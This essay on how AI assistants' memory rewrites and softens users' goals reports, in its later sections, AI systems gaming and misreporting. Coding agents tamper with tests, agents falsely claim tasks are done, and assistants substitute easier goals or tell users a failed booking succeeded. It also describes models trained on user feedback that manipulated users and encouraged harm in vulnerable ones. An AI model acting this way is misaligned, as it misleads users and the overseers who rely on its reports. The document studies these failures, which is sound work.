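The assistant's reply to a gloomy message, such as a suggestion to take a part-time job first, may also be stored as the user's own view, the error that *HaluMem* tested with planted claims. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested cases like this with 350 pairs of conversations based on customer-service tasks. In one conversation of each pair, the user stated something directly, and in the other it came from elsewhere, such as a suggestion by the assistant that the user never took up. The researchers combined seven sets of memory-writing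 instructions with seven models. In 48 of the 49 combinations, at least some claims the user hadn't endorsed were stored as if they were the user's own facts or decisions.

Only 26% of such claims reached memory, and about two-thirds of those had lost their original status. In a version where the model had to store the claim, telling it to preserve the speaker, the degree of certainty and any endorsement cut the error from 55.8% to 9.9%. Preserving the degree of certainty would also protect a goal against softening, such as a change from "will" to "might".

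Some designs try to keep moods out of memory. The memory-writing prompt in *What Deserves Memory* (2025) applies the question "Will this still be true in 6 months?" to each item. *Jarvis* (2026), a design for a voice assistant, saves something to the user's profile only if a model is at least 80% confident that the speaker is stating a lasting fact or asking the assistant to remember it. Only an explicit correction can replace an existing entry. Either rule would probably keep out "the whole idea is probably stupid", but might let through "I'm giving up on the bakery", typed on the same evening, because that is explicit and sounds permanent.

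Requiring more evidence to change a stored goal than to change a stored taste in restaurants would also help. Uddin and colleagues built something like this into their benchmark, where goals change less often than other memories.

### When letting go helps

Some softening might do people good. The psychologist Carsten Wrosch and his colleagues have long argued that giving up a goal that has become unattainable can be healthy. *The interpersonal benefits of goal adjustment capacities* explains that they distinguish between the ability to withdraw effort and commitment from such a goal and the ability to find and pursue a new one. The first spares people repeated failure, and the second gives them something else to work towards.

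Riddell, Sedikides and colleagues (2025), in *A meta-analytic review and conceptual model of the antecedents and outcomes*, combined 235 studies of how people adjust their goals. People who let go of goals more readily had somewhat less stress (a correlation of −0.25), anxiety (−0.21) and depression (−0.14), but they did not report greater wellbeing and made less progress on their goals. Taking up new goals was associated with greater wellbeing (0.26). Riddell and colleagues rate the evidence as low to moderate, because many of the studies measured everything at one point in time and studies with null results may have gone unpublished.

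An assistant that never let a goal shrink would therefore serve some users badly. But this research concerns goals that people give up themselves. Riddell and colleagues define letting go as an intentional process in which a person accepts the situation and stops trying. After a silent rewrite, the user is still pursuing the original goal while the assistant plans for a smaller one. The user also has no new goal to commit to, and the gains in wellbeing appear when people commit to one.

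The research better supports an open suggestion. People let go of goals more easily when they have an alternative, according to *You have to let go sometimes*, a review of work on giving up goals, so a user whose plan is failing might welcome a proposal for a market stall. The assistant should still word the proposal carefully, because negative feedback about whether a goal was suitable was associated with abandoning it (0.45), though that figure comes from only three studies.

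### How to measure softening

Nobody seems to have measured how much rewriting softens stored goals. The closest tests check whether a stored item is still recognizable. In *MemFail* (2026), a model judges whether a stored preference has kept its identity, so turning "sushi" into "Asian food" counts as an error. A softened goal such as "User hopes to open a bakery around 2028" would probably pass, because it is still recognizable as the same goal.

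A direct test would start with real goals in people's own words, some firm and some tentative. The researchers would place them in ordinary conversations, let several memory systems store and rewrite them, and have raters score the original and stored texts for how demanding, definite and urgent they are. The raters should not know which text is which. If s is the score of the original wording of goal i and s′ the score of the stored version, the average change over n goals is

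$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s'_i - s_i)$$

A negative B means that the system softens goals on average. The test must include tentative goals as well as firm ones, because a goal at the top of the scale can only move down. With firm goals alone, the test would show softening even in a system that merely makes every note sound alike.

Small changes to the conversations would help separate the causes. The researchers could test for caution by comparing a risky plan with a safe one in the same wording. They could test for judgments of feasibility by varying the odds of success, or by keeping the goal fixed and changing the user's name, as Born and colleagues did. They could test for the effect of bad weeks by adding a discouraged remark to some conversations and an equally cheerful one to others, then checking whether the discouraged remarks lower the goals more than the cheerful ones raise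 them. Some conversations should contain a real change of mind, so that a system that never updates anything can't get a perfect score.

Finally, the researchers should show each participant the stored version and ask whether it still describes their goal. Raters can judge whether "perhaps around 2028" is weaker than "by spring 2028", but only the participant who wants the bakery can say whether the difference matters to them.

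## What happens when summaries are rewritten repeatedly

An assistant may rewrite a stored goal dozens of times in a year, and the damage from one rewrite is a poor guide to the damage from twelve. Errors build up because the model often works from its own last version instead of the user's words. The total change from the original wording after many rewrites is called *drift*.

If the March version of the bakery note leaves out the two years of lower income, the April version has nothing to restore them from. Likewise, if the April version adds "while keeping a financial safety net", the May rewrite will treat the safety net as something the user asked for. Each rewrite adds its own errors to the ones it inherits, and these errors stay until the user happens to bring the subject up again.

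OpenAI's descriptions of ChatGPT's memory don't settle whether it works like this, since they mention both the chat history and a continually updated summary.

### Two models of accumulation

Some arithmetic shows how small errors add up. All the inputs here are assumptions, since nobody has measured these rates for personal goals.

Assume that each of the bakery goal's four parts (target, deadline, accepted cost and the instruction about bad weeks) survives a rewrite with probability 0.97, independently of the others, and that a lost part never comes back. The probability that all four survive n rewrites is

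$$P_n = 0.97^{4n}$$

If a stored goal has four parts, and each independently has a 97% chance of surviving a rewrite, the chance that all four survive is 89% after one rewrite and 23% after twelve, or a year of monthly rewrites. After twelve, each part has a 69% chance of still being there, and an average of 2.8 parts remain. The typical note is then missing one or two parts but still reads well.

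It is unrealistic to assume that every part of a goal is equally likely to survive a rewrite. The coding-agent summaries described earlier lost instructions about how to work far more often than requirements about what to build. If the target has a 99% chance of surviving each rewrite and the instruction about bad weeks has a 90% chance, their chances of surviving twelve rewrites are 89% and 28%. One severe rewrite may also cut everything except the target at once. If losses cluster in this way, more goals would stay fully intact than the formula predicts, and more would lose nearly everything.

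The other model concerns how firmly the note is worded. Put the strength of a goal on a scale from 0 (a passing thought) to 1 (a firm commitment), and assume that each rewrite moves it a fraction k of the way towards a typical level a:

$$s_{n+1} = s_n + k(a - s_n)$$

Repeating this n times from the starting strength s₀ gives

$$s_n = a + (1-k)^n (s_0 - a)$$

With s₀ = 0.95, a = 0.6 and k = 0.1, strength falls to 0.915 after one rewrite and about 0.70 after twelve. The first rewrite causes the largest drop, 0.035, but the total drop is 0.25, so someone who compared each version only with the previous one would find little to object to.

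A tentative goal, by contrast, becomes firmer. One that starts at 0.3 reaches about 0.52 after twelve rewrites, and "User might open a bakery someday" slowly turns into a plan. Under this model, all goals end up sounding alike, and only the ones the user held firmly soften.

A note can keep all four parts while its wording weakens, as in "User hopes to open a bakery around 2028, is open to earning less for a while, and would like support in hard weeks." A check for missing parts would not catch this.

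### The telephone game

Psychologists have long studied the second model by passing stories along chains of people, as in the game of telephone, to see what survives. According to the theory, which *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) summarizes, a chain in which each person sees only the previous person's version drifts towards what its members already expect and away from the evidence.

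Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, tried this with six language models. They started from 20 texts written by people, including scientific abstracts, and had a model process each text 50 times, always working from its last output. The instruction was to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it. The researchers scored toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length, and then fitted a straight line that predicts a text's final score from its initial one:

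$$\text{final} = c + b \times \text{initial}$$

If b is between −1 and 1, repeating the process leads to a stable value, c/(1−b), called an attractor. Its strength is 1−b. In the bakery model, b is 0.28 after twelve rewrites, meaning that 28% of the original difference between two goals is left. Every combination of model, instruction and property had an attractor. Attractors were stronger when the instruction left more freedom, so they were strongest for "continue", weaker for "take inspiration" and weakest for "rephrase". This is a concern for memory because an instruction to keep whatever is most useful gives a model more freedom than one to rephrase without changing the meaning.

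The attractors differ between models, at least for length. Repeated processing by GPT-3.5 shortened texts on average, while GPT-4o-mini lengthened them. If a company changes the model behind its memory feature, the attractors for its users' notes may therefore change too.

*LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested how well facts survive repeated rewriting. Models translated short English documents into another language and back 100 times. One news item was about a lorry driver who was fined after a load of slabs fell off the lorry and wrecked a car. After 100 rounds through Thai, it had become a story about a small car that received $50,000 in compensation after a rock hit it and caused an explosion. Translating through French preserved the facts much better. Stricter prompts also helped, as did a low temperature, which makes the choice of words less random.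 At a temperature near zero, accuracy dropped slightly in the first two rounds and then held steady. The models were small, with seven to nine billion parameters, and a memory system has no need to translate the goals it stores. But rephrasing in English also lost facts, and the loss hadn't levelled off after 100 rounds.

Later work found that repeated rewriting does not always converge. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (Geng, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens when single sentences are rephrased 50 times. When the model always picked the likeliest next word, it usually fell into a loop within a few steps, such as alternating between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". When it chose words with some randomness, it often kept producing new sentences. Stored goals could therefore keep changing without settling.

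The pull seems to come from the models rather than from repeated change alone. In *Mutation Without Variation* (Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky, 2026), models altered small computer programs 300 times in a row. In 87% of the chains, more than 93% of the changes returned to a program structure that had already appeared. An older method, which replaces random pieces of a program, showed no comparable convergence.

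*Lost Before Translation* (Ghafouri and Ferrara, 2026) describes the experiment closest to rewriting a stored goal. Gemini 3.0 Flash relayed texts through 100 steps, with instructions at each step to pass on the important parts. A short news article began with 26 marked facts and ended with about nine, and most of the loss came in the first 20 steps. The name of the city always survived. Quotations, hedges and the article's one duration, two years, were among the kinds of detail that disappeared fastest. The bakery goal also contains a two-year duration.

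Ghafouri and Ferrara also relayed ten texts about artificial sweeteners that gave the same facts with different degrees of certainty. The texts started between 2.4 and 7.2 on a ten-point scale, and all ended near 4.4. The three most assertive levels lost 2.27 points on average, and the two most hedged gained 1.70. This closely matches the second model's predictions, including the rise in weak statements. It differs from the single rewrites of opinion pieces, which tended to make people sound more confident. The task may explain the difference, since these rewrites relayed the important parts of a factual text, while the others polished an argument.

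Another test used five versions of a social media post announcing a new job in a new city, ranging from a flat statement to one with capital letters and tears. All five lost emotional intensity, and the two most intense lost more than three points on a seven-point scale.

### When agents rewrite their own lessons

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough test of repeated rewriting in a functioning memory system, reported in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*. They studied AI agents that keep notes on how to do tasks. After each task, a model condenses what happened into a lesson and works it into its existing notes, which it consults on later tasks. The tasks included household chores in a text game, shopping on a simulated website and ARC-AGI puzzles, which require inferring a rule from pairs of coloured grids and applying it to a new grid.

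The agents learned from successful attempts or correct solutions, so bad experience could not explain bad notes. Zhang and colleagues varied only the schedule. In the one-pass condition, the model saw all the records at once and wrote its notes in a single update. In the streamed condition, it received the same records a few at a time and revised its notes after each batch. On the household tasks, scores were 17 to 38 percentage points lower with streaming than with one pass.

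Notes often helped at first. In a set of simulated science tasks, the score peaked after about 20 updates and then declined until the test ended at 100 updates. On the shopping site, the score was 0.64 with lessons from 8 examples and 0.20 with lessons from 128, the same as with no notes.

The best-known result concerns 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without notes. After the researchers streamed the correct solutions to those puzzles through the update process, GPT-5.4 did far worse on them. The paper's abstract reports that the model failed on 54% of the puzzles, but the body reports that accuracy fell to 54%, and the data support the body. In the run that the paper plots, the model solved 10 of the 19 after ten rounds (52.6%), and it averaged 55.8% over ten repeats of the experiment, so the failure rate was about 45%.

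The repeats also weaken the contrast with one-pass notes. With those notes, the model scored at or near 100% in the original run but averaged 70.0% over ten repeats. Part of that drop may reflect luck in the original run, since the researchers had picked puzzles that the model had already solved. A larger set of 33 puzzles gives a fairer picture of how repeated updates affect scores. On that set, GPT-5.4 averaged 58.5% without notes, 55.1% after one round of updates and 38.5% after ten.

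Zhang and colleagues also gave four other models full control of their notes, through a coding agent that could inspect, revise and delete them. This table shows the percentage of 50 puzzles solved:

| Model | No notes | Best score | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78 | 80 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 58 | 48 |
| GLM 5.2 | 22 | 44 | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28 | 40 | 18 |

All four models' scores peaked and then declined. Claude Sonnet 5 still finished eight points above its score without notes, although the paper's caption says that all four fell to or below theirs. Measuring from the best of several scores exaggerates any decline, because the best one is partly luck and each puzzle is worth two points. Luck could explain a good part of a 10-point fall but probably not a 22-point one.

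To find out which part of the process did the harm, the researchers removed pieces of it. These are GPT-5.4's scores after 400 updates, with one new record per update:

| What the model could do at each update | Score |
|---|---|
| Add, delete and rewrite notes (the default) | 43.2 |
| Only add notes, with the old notes visible | 50.0 |
| Add and delete notes, but never rewrite them | 64.0 |
| Only add notes, with the old notes hidden | 70.0 |
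| Keep the raw records and write no notes | 76.6 |

With no memory the score was 38.6, so 400 rounds of default rewriting gained less than five points, while the raw records gained 38. Zhang and colleagues call rewriting the most damaging single step, and forbidding rewriting while still allowing deletion recovered 20.8 points. But hiding the old notes from the model made about as much difference, which suggests that a faulty note can spread without anyone editing it, because the model reads it while writing the next one. Hiding the notes isn't a practical fix, because the model can't avoid duplicating notes it can't see, and hiding them no longer helped with eight records per update. The three middle scores appear to come from single runs, so their order is uncertain.

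Even the best streamed variant scored 6.6 points below the raw records, because condensing a record just once discards some information.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the length of the notes could explain the decline. Padding the prompt to about 790,000 tokens lowered performance by less than four points, far less than rewriting did. They also tested seven published memory systems, including Mem0, and the performance of each fell from its peak in at least one setting.

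### Three kinds of faulty note

The study traces the faults to three mechanisms. All the evidence comes from notes about tasks, and the bakery examples below are invented.

One problem is misgrouping, where the model combines records that don't belong together. GPT-5.4 could sort the puzzles into their six types when given time, but when it had to condense at every step, it often merged puzzles of different types into one lesson. One such lesson included instructions to look for matching shapes and recolour their centres, for a type of puzzle that required neither. Similarly, if the bakery user also helps a sister plan a café, a model might combine the two and write "User wants to open a café and bakery with their sister."

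Another is interference, where a lesson loses the conditions under which it applies and then misleads the agent elsewhere. In a sequence of 15 science tasks, an agent that merged its notes from every task into one set finished 203 points behind an agent that wrote fresh notes for each task. Overgeneralized notes built up about five times as fast in the shared set. In the bakery goal, "Don't let me talk myself out of it after a bad week" could become "User wants encouragement to stick with their plans." If the user later hurts a knee while training for a marathon and considers dropping out, the assistant might then urge them to keep running.

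The last mechanism is overfitting. When the researchers kept giving the agent one kind of puzzle, its notes came to fit the examples it had seen. It could still solve exact repeats but failed on slight variations. If a user spends a month asking about ovens, the assistant might store the goal "User wants to buy a second-hand deck oven", which wouldn't help when the user asks about a lease.

Repeated rewriting can also remove the useful detail from a note that stays on topic. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5-mini rewrite a lesson about a puzzle 50 times. The puzzle's rule was to recolour the largest object. The first version of the lesson included "max size". The fiftieth was an instruction to find the maximum of "a derived per-object numeric attribute", without naming the attribute, which made it useless for solving the puzzle. The equivalent for the bakery would be "User wants to reach a significant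 professional milestone by a target date."

Zhang's plain-language account of the same research, *Useful memories become faulty when continuously updated by LLMs*, attributes the loss of specific details to the model's tendency to produce likely words, since a detail such as one particular colour is the least predictable thing in the text. If this explanation is right, the bakery user's most personal conditions would be the most likely to be lost.

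### A user who keeps talking

Unlike puzzle notes or relayed news articles, a stored goal has an owner who can object. If the user types "I'm still aiming for spring 2028", the assistant has new evidence about the deadline for its next rewrite.

In the second model, if the user restates the whole goal after every third rewrite and each restatement returns the goal to full strength, its strength never falls below 0.86. Without correction, it falls to 0.70 after twelve rewrites. In the first model, the same schedule keeps the chance of an intact goal at 69% or higher.

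But people don't restate whole goals. They keep mentioning the bakery but may go a year without repeating the instruction about bad weeks, because they gave it to avoid arguing the point again. We don't know how much conversation corrects a stored goal, because the telephone-game experiments and the puzzle study didn't include users.

### Going back to the original records

The remedy that fits this evidence is to keep the user's own sentences and write each new summary from them. For the bakery, the software would store the three original sentences with their date, along with later statements relevant to the goal, such as the message about the lost lease. At each consolidation, the model would read those statements in order and write a new summary without seeing the old one, so errors in the old summary would not carry over.

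With rebuilding, the twelfth version in the first model would have the same 89% chance of being complete as the first. In the second model, strength would stay at 0.915, one step below the original. Each rebuilt version would still carry the bias of a single rewrite, such as a tendency to add cautions, but that bias would no longer compound.

Colaco and Lahjouji (2026), in *What to Keep, What to Forget*, compared the two approaches directly. An agent read a long document in pieces and then had to recall twelve facts scattered through it. One version repeatedly replaced its working memory with a new summary. The other archived every piece and looked up the relevant one when asked. The archive version recalled about 95% of the facts however often the agent had condensed its memory. The summarizing version recalled between 33% and 56%, and did worst when it summarized most often. The experiment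 used one small model with 1.5 billion parameters, and a stronger model would lose fewer facts. It also tested looking up archived pieces, and a system that rebuilt a summary from them would still lose some information.

Consolidating less often also helps. In the puzzle study, the model's final score was 43.2 when it updated its notes after every record, 47.8 when it updated them after every 8 records, and 59.0 after every 32. Zhang and colleagues think that a larger batch makes it easier to see which records belong together. But 59.0 is still well below the 76.6 the model achieved with the raw records.

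Consolidating rarely is useful even when every summary is written from the originals. If each summary has an 89% chance of keeping every part, there is a 77% chance that at least one of twelve will lack a part, and the assistant may act on that one before the next replaces it. *RecMem* (2026) describes a memory system that stores raw conversations in searchable form and uses a model to condense them only when similar content keeps coming up. A condition that the user mentioned once would probably never reach the condensed notes, but a search might still find it in the raw store.

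Raw records have drawbacks. They keep growing, and Zhang and colleagues accept that an agent can't rely on them alone forever. The model also has to resolve any contradictions in them, which was the weakest point of Mem0's add-only software. And the software has to decide which of a user's thousands of sentences concern the goal. It will sometimes choose badly, but any sentence it overlooks stays in the record for the next attempt.

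Saving space is a weak reason to replace a user's stated goal with a summary. Summaries make sense for a year of chat logs, but the bakery user's three sentences total 26 words, about as long as most of the notes that might replace them. An assistant could keep a summary for quick reference and still include the original sentences in its context whenever it plans something that depends on the goal.

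When a user deletes a chat, the software should also delete the original sentences it saved from that chat. After that, it can't rebuild the stored goal from those sentences, and further rewriting can only move the goal further from what the user said. The software could delete the goal too, or ask the user to state it again. If it does neither, it should at least stop rewriting the goal.

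## Drift toward goals the assistant can satisfy more easily

Paraphrase, caution and repeated condensing can all change a goal without anyone gaining from the change. The pressure is stronger when a company scores an assistant on whether users reach their stored goals and also lets it edit those goals, because the assistant can then raise its score by helping the user or by changing the goal. *Goal substitution* means replacing a goal with a related one that the assistant can satisfy more easily.

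An assistant can raise its measured success rate much more by rewriting a goal than by helping the user reach it. Suppose the bakery user has a 10% chance of opening their own bakery by spring 2028 without help, and a 15% chance with two years of good help with leases, loans and budgets. Suppose also that they would have an 80% chance of meeting the stored goal if it read "User wants to explore baking as a side activity". Help would add 5 points to the measured success rate, and the rewrite would add 70. With the rewrite, the user's real chance of opening a bakery would stay at 10%, or fall if the assistant then steered them towards a hobby.

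The user might notice the rewrite. If a noticed rewrite scores zero, rewriting still scores higher on average than helping unless the user notices more than 81% of the time. If the penalty for a noticed rewrite equals the reward for a success, that threshold falls to about 36%. A smaller edit is harder to notice. Changing "their own bakery" to "their own bakery or market stall" might raise measured success to 35%, a gain still five times as large as the gain from helping.

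This argument applies only if assistants are scored on whether they reach goals, and OpenAI's published memory tests cover recall, preferences and staying current instead. But a company selling agents that work on goals between conversations will want to know how often those agents succeed.

### How developers can select for it by accident

A developer's choice of prompt can cause this drift even if the assistant isn't trying to improve its score. Suppose a developer tests two prompts for the background model that writes memories. One tells it to keep the user's wording, and the other tells it to keep goals "current and achievable". Users rate 70% of conversations as good with the wording prompt and 72% with the achievable prompt. With 10,000 conversations for each, the gap is about three times its standard error, so the developer sensibly decides that it is real and adopts the achievable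 prompt without looking at the stored goals. The ratings may be higher because people enjoy talking about Sunday baking more than about a missed savings target.

Repeating such tests does not make them safer. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that when a program repeatedly replaces itself with versions that score higher on a time-limited benchmark, the score can rise at every replacement while the number of tasks the program could solve without a time limit falls. The benchmark misses this loss because the program could solve the lost tasks only after the time limit. The proof involves no adversary, and a longer time limit would reveal the loss. Similarly, a ratings test that lasts a few weeks can't detect the loss of a bakery that would have opened in two years.

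Something similar has happened with a deployed assistant's replies. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. For this update, OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that guide training. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but users in a small trial liked it, and OpenAI released it. The company began withdrawing the update within days.

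OpenAI also saw cases where memory made the flattery worse, though it had no evidence of a general effect. Nothing in its account suggests that the update changed anyone's stored goals. But OpenAI chose the model because users approved of it, despite its own testers' doubts, and a company could choose a memory prompt the same way. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems even when trial results are good.

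### Four ways for a goal to be easier

A substitute goal can suit the assistant or its maker for several reasons, and the score the maker chooses affects which kind of substitute prevails. The rewrites in this table are invented.

| The new goal is... | Possible rewrite | Score that favours it |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to meet | User wants to explore baking as a side activity. | Share of goals reached |
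| Easy to measure | User wants to save a fixed sum every month. | Progress that software can count |
| Pleasant to discuss | User wants to collect ideas for a dream bakery. | Ratings of conversations |
| Profitable for the provider | User wants daily planning sessions with the assistant. | Retention or revenue |

These properties don't always go together. Saving a fixed sum every month is easy to count but may be very hard to do, so a company that rewarded countable progress could make a goal narrower without making it easier. A user could enjoy collecting ideas for a dream bakery for years, and conversation ratings wouldn't show that the user had never looked at a lease. Helping the user succeed could raise or lower profit, because a user who opens a bakery may cancel the subscription or may need the assistant more.

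*Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) argues that many AI systems organize memory around the firm's goals, such as conversion and retention, instead of the user's projects. It suggests that companies should state explicitly whose goals the memory serves. The argument is plausible but theoretical, and the paper doesn't measure how any company's memory system affects users' stored goals.

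Conversation ratings may also give developers little reason to keep memory accurate. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people comparing replies written with and without access to memory preferred the reply with memory in 38.7% of comparisons and the one without it in 41.9%. When the prompt pushed the model to personalize more aggressively, they preferred the reply without memory 49.3% of the time. If people like replies that don't use the stored goal about as much as replies that do, ratings of single replies give little information about whether the goal is still right.

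### Changing the measure of success

Researchers studied this problem long before assistants had memories. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to get more of a numerical reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the reward the designers intend from the reward the agent actually receives. An agent tampers when it inappropriately influences the process that produces the reward, either by changing the rule that assigns the reward or by changing the information that rule receives. An assistant changes the rule if it edits the bakery goal, and it changes the information if it records one cake stall at a school fair as "User opened a bakery".

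The paper's running example is a small grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants only diamonds, but the reward rule mistakenly favours rocks until the agent visits the user, who corrects it. The agent can also change the rule's settings by standing on certain squares. An ordinary agent gets the most reward by changing the rule to reward both and then collecting everything, which leaves the user with unwanted rocks among the diamonds.

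In 2019, Everitt and colleagues wrote that agents of the time mostly lacked the ability to tamper seriously. Coding agents now have that ability, because they can often edit the automated tests used to judge their work. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists "test-oracle tampering" among the ways coding agents earn undeserved reward. The agent changes the tests, the expected outputs or other material used to decide whether its code is correct. An assistant that edits a stored goal and then reports success against it would be doing much the same.

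Agents can also meet a narrow version of the task and leave the rest undone. *SpecBench* (2026) gives coding agents a written specification and a set of visible tests, then runs hidden tests that combine the same features as a real user would. Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones, and the gap grew by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size. *SpecBench* treats the whole gap as a sign of agents gaming the tests. Some of it is probably ordinary failure, since making features work together is harder than making each work alone, but the result is the same for a user. A stored goal resembles the visible tests because an assistant can satisfy its text and miss much of what the person had in mind.

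*AgentHeal* (2026) examines what web agents report when they can't reach the page they need. It labels the outcome "goal substitution" when the agent's report answers a related but different question, such as one about another year. An agent that uses a different version of a document and admits it gets a separate label. In the bakery example, an assistant that says "I couldn't find a lease within your budget, so here are some market stalls" also admits the change, which leaves the user's goal unchanged and lets the user decide.

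Agents often claim to have finished when they haven't. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found that 69.3% of the false claims in agents' work reports overstated how far the task had succeeded. In one case, an agent passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had sent the code to the wrong place, so the user didn't get what they asked for.

*The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) took away a tool that the agent needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system. Across nine deployed systems, false reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4%, though the step was unfinished both before and after the change. The agents may have been reporting on their own share of the work as if it were the whole task. Because the experiment made both changes together, it can't show which mattered more.

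All of this evidence comes from coding, web searches and office tasks, where a researcher can check whether the work is complete. It makes goal substitution a realistic worry for agents that work on personal goals, but it can't be used to estimate how often those agents would substitute goals.

### When the AI can change what a person wants

Besides tampering with the text, an assistant can influence the person it is supposed to satisfy. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) presents a formal model of this that extends the Markov decision process, the standard description of a reinforcement learning problem. An ordinary Markov decision process has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a function T that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function R that scores each step and never changes.

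A Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, or DR-MDP, adds a set Θ of states that the person's mind can be in:

$$M = \langle S, \Theta, A, T, R_\theta \rangle$$

Each θ in Θ covers whatever affects the person's judgment, including preferences, beliefs and emotions, and has its own reward function R_θ. The transition function becomes

$$T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

so the AI's action a can change both the outside situation s and the person's state of mind θ. In the bakery example, s includes the user's savings and any lease, and θ records whether the user wants a bakery or is content with a hobby. The stored note is separate from θ. A rewrite changes the note directly, and it changes θ only if the user comes to want what the note now describes.

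Most training methods treat a person's preferences as fixed, but the feedback they use comes from people as they are at the time. A system that maximizes total feedback can therefore gain by changing people so that they give better feedback. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with Bob, who would hate for a recommender system to show him conspiracy theories but would love them if he became a conspiracy theorist. The system loses 100 points for the first recommendation and gains 100 for each later one. By the third recommendation its total is positive, so it maximizes the total by converting Bob.

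This incentive depends on the planning horizon, meaning how far ahead the system counts rewards. Carroll and colleagues prove, for a simple class of DR-MDPs, that influencing the person becomes the best policy at a long enough horizon if it raises the long-run average reward. Shortening the horizon removes some of these incentives, but not the incentive for influence that raises reward immediately, such as clickbait.

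They then compare eight definitions of what an aligned AI should maximize:

| Definition | Whose judgment counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Rewards making the person easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end, applied to everything | Ignores earlier objections to the influence |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can lock in old wishes, or still push the person away from them |
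| Natural shifts reward | The person's as it would have developed without the AI | Can still reward influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, provided the AI leaves their natural development unchanged | May allow little beyond doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, ignoring the future | Still rewards influence that works immediately |
| Privileged reward | One state of mind chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it |
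| ParetoUD | Every state of mind the person could reach | Often permits only doing nothing |

ParetoUD allows only policies that every possible version of the person would rate at least as highly as no help from the AI. Among these, it picks one that can't be improved for one version without making it worse for another. Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight definitions either allow unwanted influence or are too cautious to be practical.

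Some invented ratings show how three of these definitions treat the bakery example. The user rates each month of the assistant's behaviour, and one month of encouragement towards a hobby makes them permanently content with a hobby.

| What the assistant does | Rating by a user who wants the bakery | Rating by a user content with a hobby |
|---|---|---|
| Helps with the bakery | 4 | −6 |
| Encourages the hobby | −6 | 8 |
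| Nothing | 0 | 0 |

Under real-time reward, 24 months of help with the bakery earn 96 points. Encouraging the hobby loses 6 points in the first month and earns 8 in each of the other 23, for a total of 178. To maximize this reward, the assistant should therefore talk the user out of the bakery. Helping earns more over three months, 12 points to 10, but steering earns more over four months or longer. The definition is tempting because the user really is happier by the end.

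Using initial reward leads to the opposite result, because every month is scored by the user's original wish for a bakery. Helping with the bakery earns 96 points, and encouraging the hobby loses 144. But if the user takes a job they love in month six and no longer wants a bakery, the assistant still earns 4 points a month for sending them leases. It may even gain by talking them back into the plan. Carroll and colleagues describe a similar case, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man wants above all to be a poet. An assistant that maximizes his initial reward encourages him, and he becomes a poet and hates it.

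ParetoUD rejects both helping with the bakery and encouraging the hobby. A user content with the hobby would rate help with the bakery as worse than doing nothing, and a user who wants the bakery would rate encouragement of the hobby as worse than doing nothing. With these ratings, no mixture of the two satisfies both versions of the user, so the assistant does nothing. That protects the user from influence, but it is useless to someone who asked for help with a bakery.

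Carroll and colleagues use small examples like these to prove that each definition can fail, but the examples don't show how often it would fail in practice. Carroll and colleagues also assume that the designer knows every state of mind a person could reach and how the AI's actions would change it. Real assistants know much less, which makes the choice harder.

Later work has mostly extended the diagnosis. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, build on DR-MDPs and propose judging an AI by how it influences the development of people's preferences over time. They separate short-term wants, practical goals, long-term commitments and values, which can conflict. In the bakery example, a wish for a quiet weekend is a short-term want and shouldn't overwrite a plan the user has committed to for two years, while choosing a different street for the shop changes only the means. Their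 framework is theoretical and has not yet produced a working assistant. According to *Long-term Measurements* (2026), most training methods and metrics for language models still don't model preferences that change.

### Models that learned to talk users out of a request

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether training on user feedback produces manipulation. They had other language models play users who approved or disapproved of replies from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training. They then trained Llama towards the approved replies and repeated the process for several rounds.

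The booking experiment is the closest published analogue to goal substitution in a personal assistant. A user asked the model to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad feedback when the model mentioned the error. After training, the model often said that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it instead tried to weaken the wish it couldn't satisfy, with questions such as "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?"

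Williams and colleagues then used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the trained model from lying about bookings, but it learned to steer users away from booking, which was harder for the filter to detect. Similarly, a check on stored goals that catches false claims such as "User opened a bakery" might miss a gentle suggestion that this is a bad year for bakeries.

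In another experiment, users talked to the model as if to a therapist, and only 2% of them would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognize those users from details about them and encouraged their harmful behaviour, while treating everyone else properly. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity showed no difference from the original model. An average over all users could also hide a memory system that softened goals only for people who were easily discouraged. Williams and colleagues mention memory features as one way a model could treat a particular person differently.

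When made to write out its reasoning before replying, the model almost always justified its harmful replies by appealing to the user's wellbeing. An assistant could explain lowering a user's goal in equally caring terms, so such an explanation is weak evidence that the change was right.

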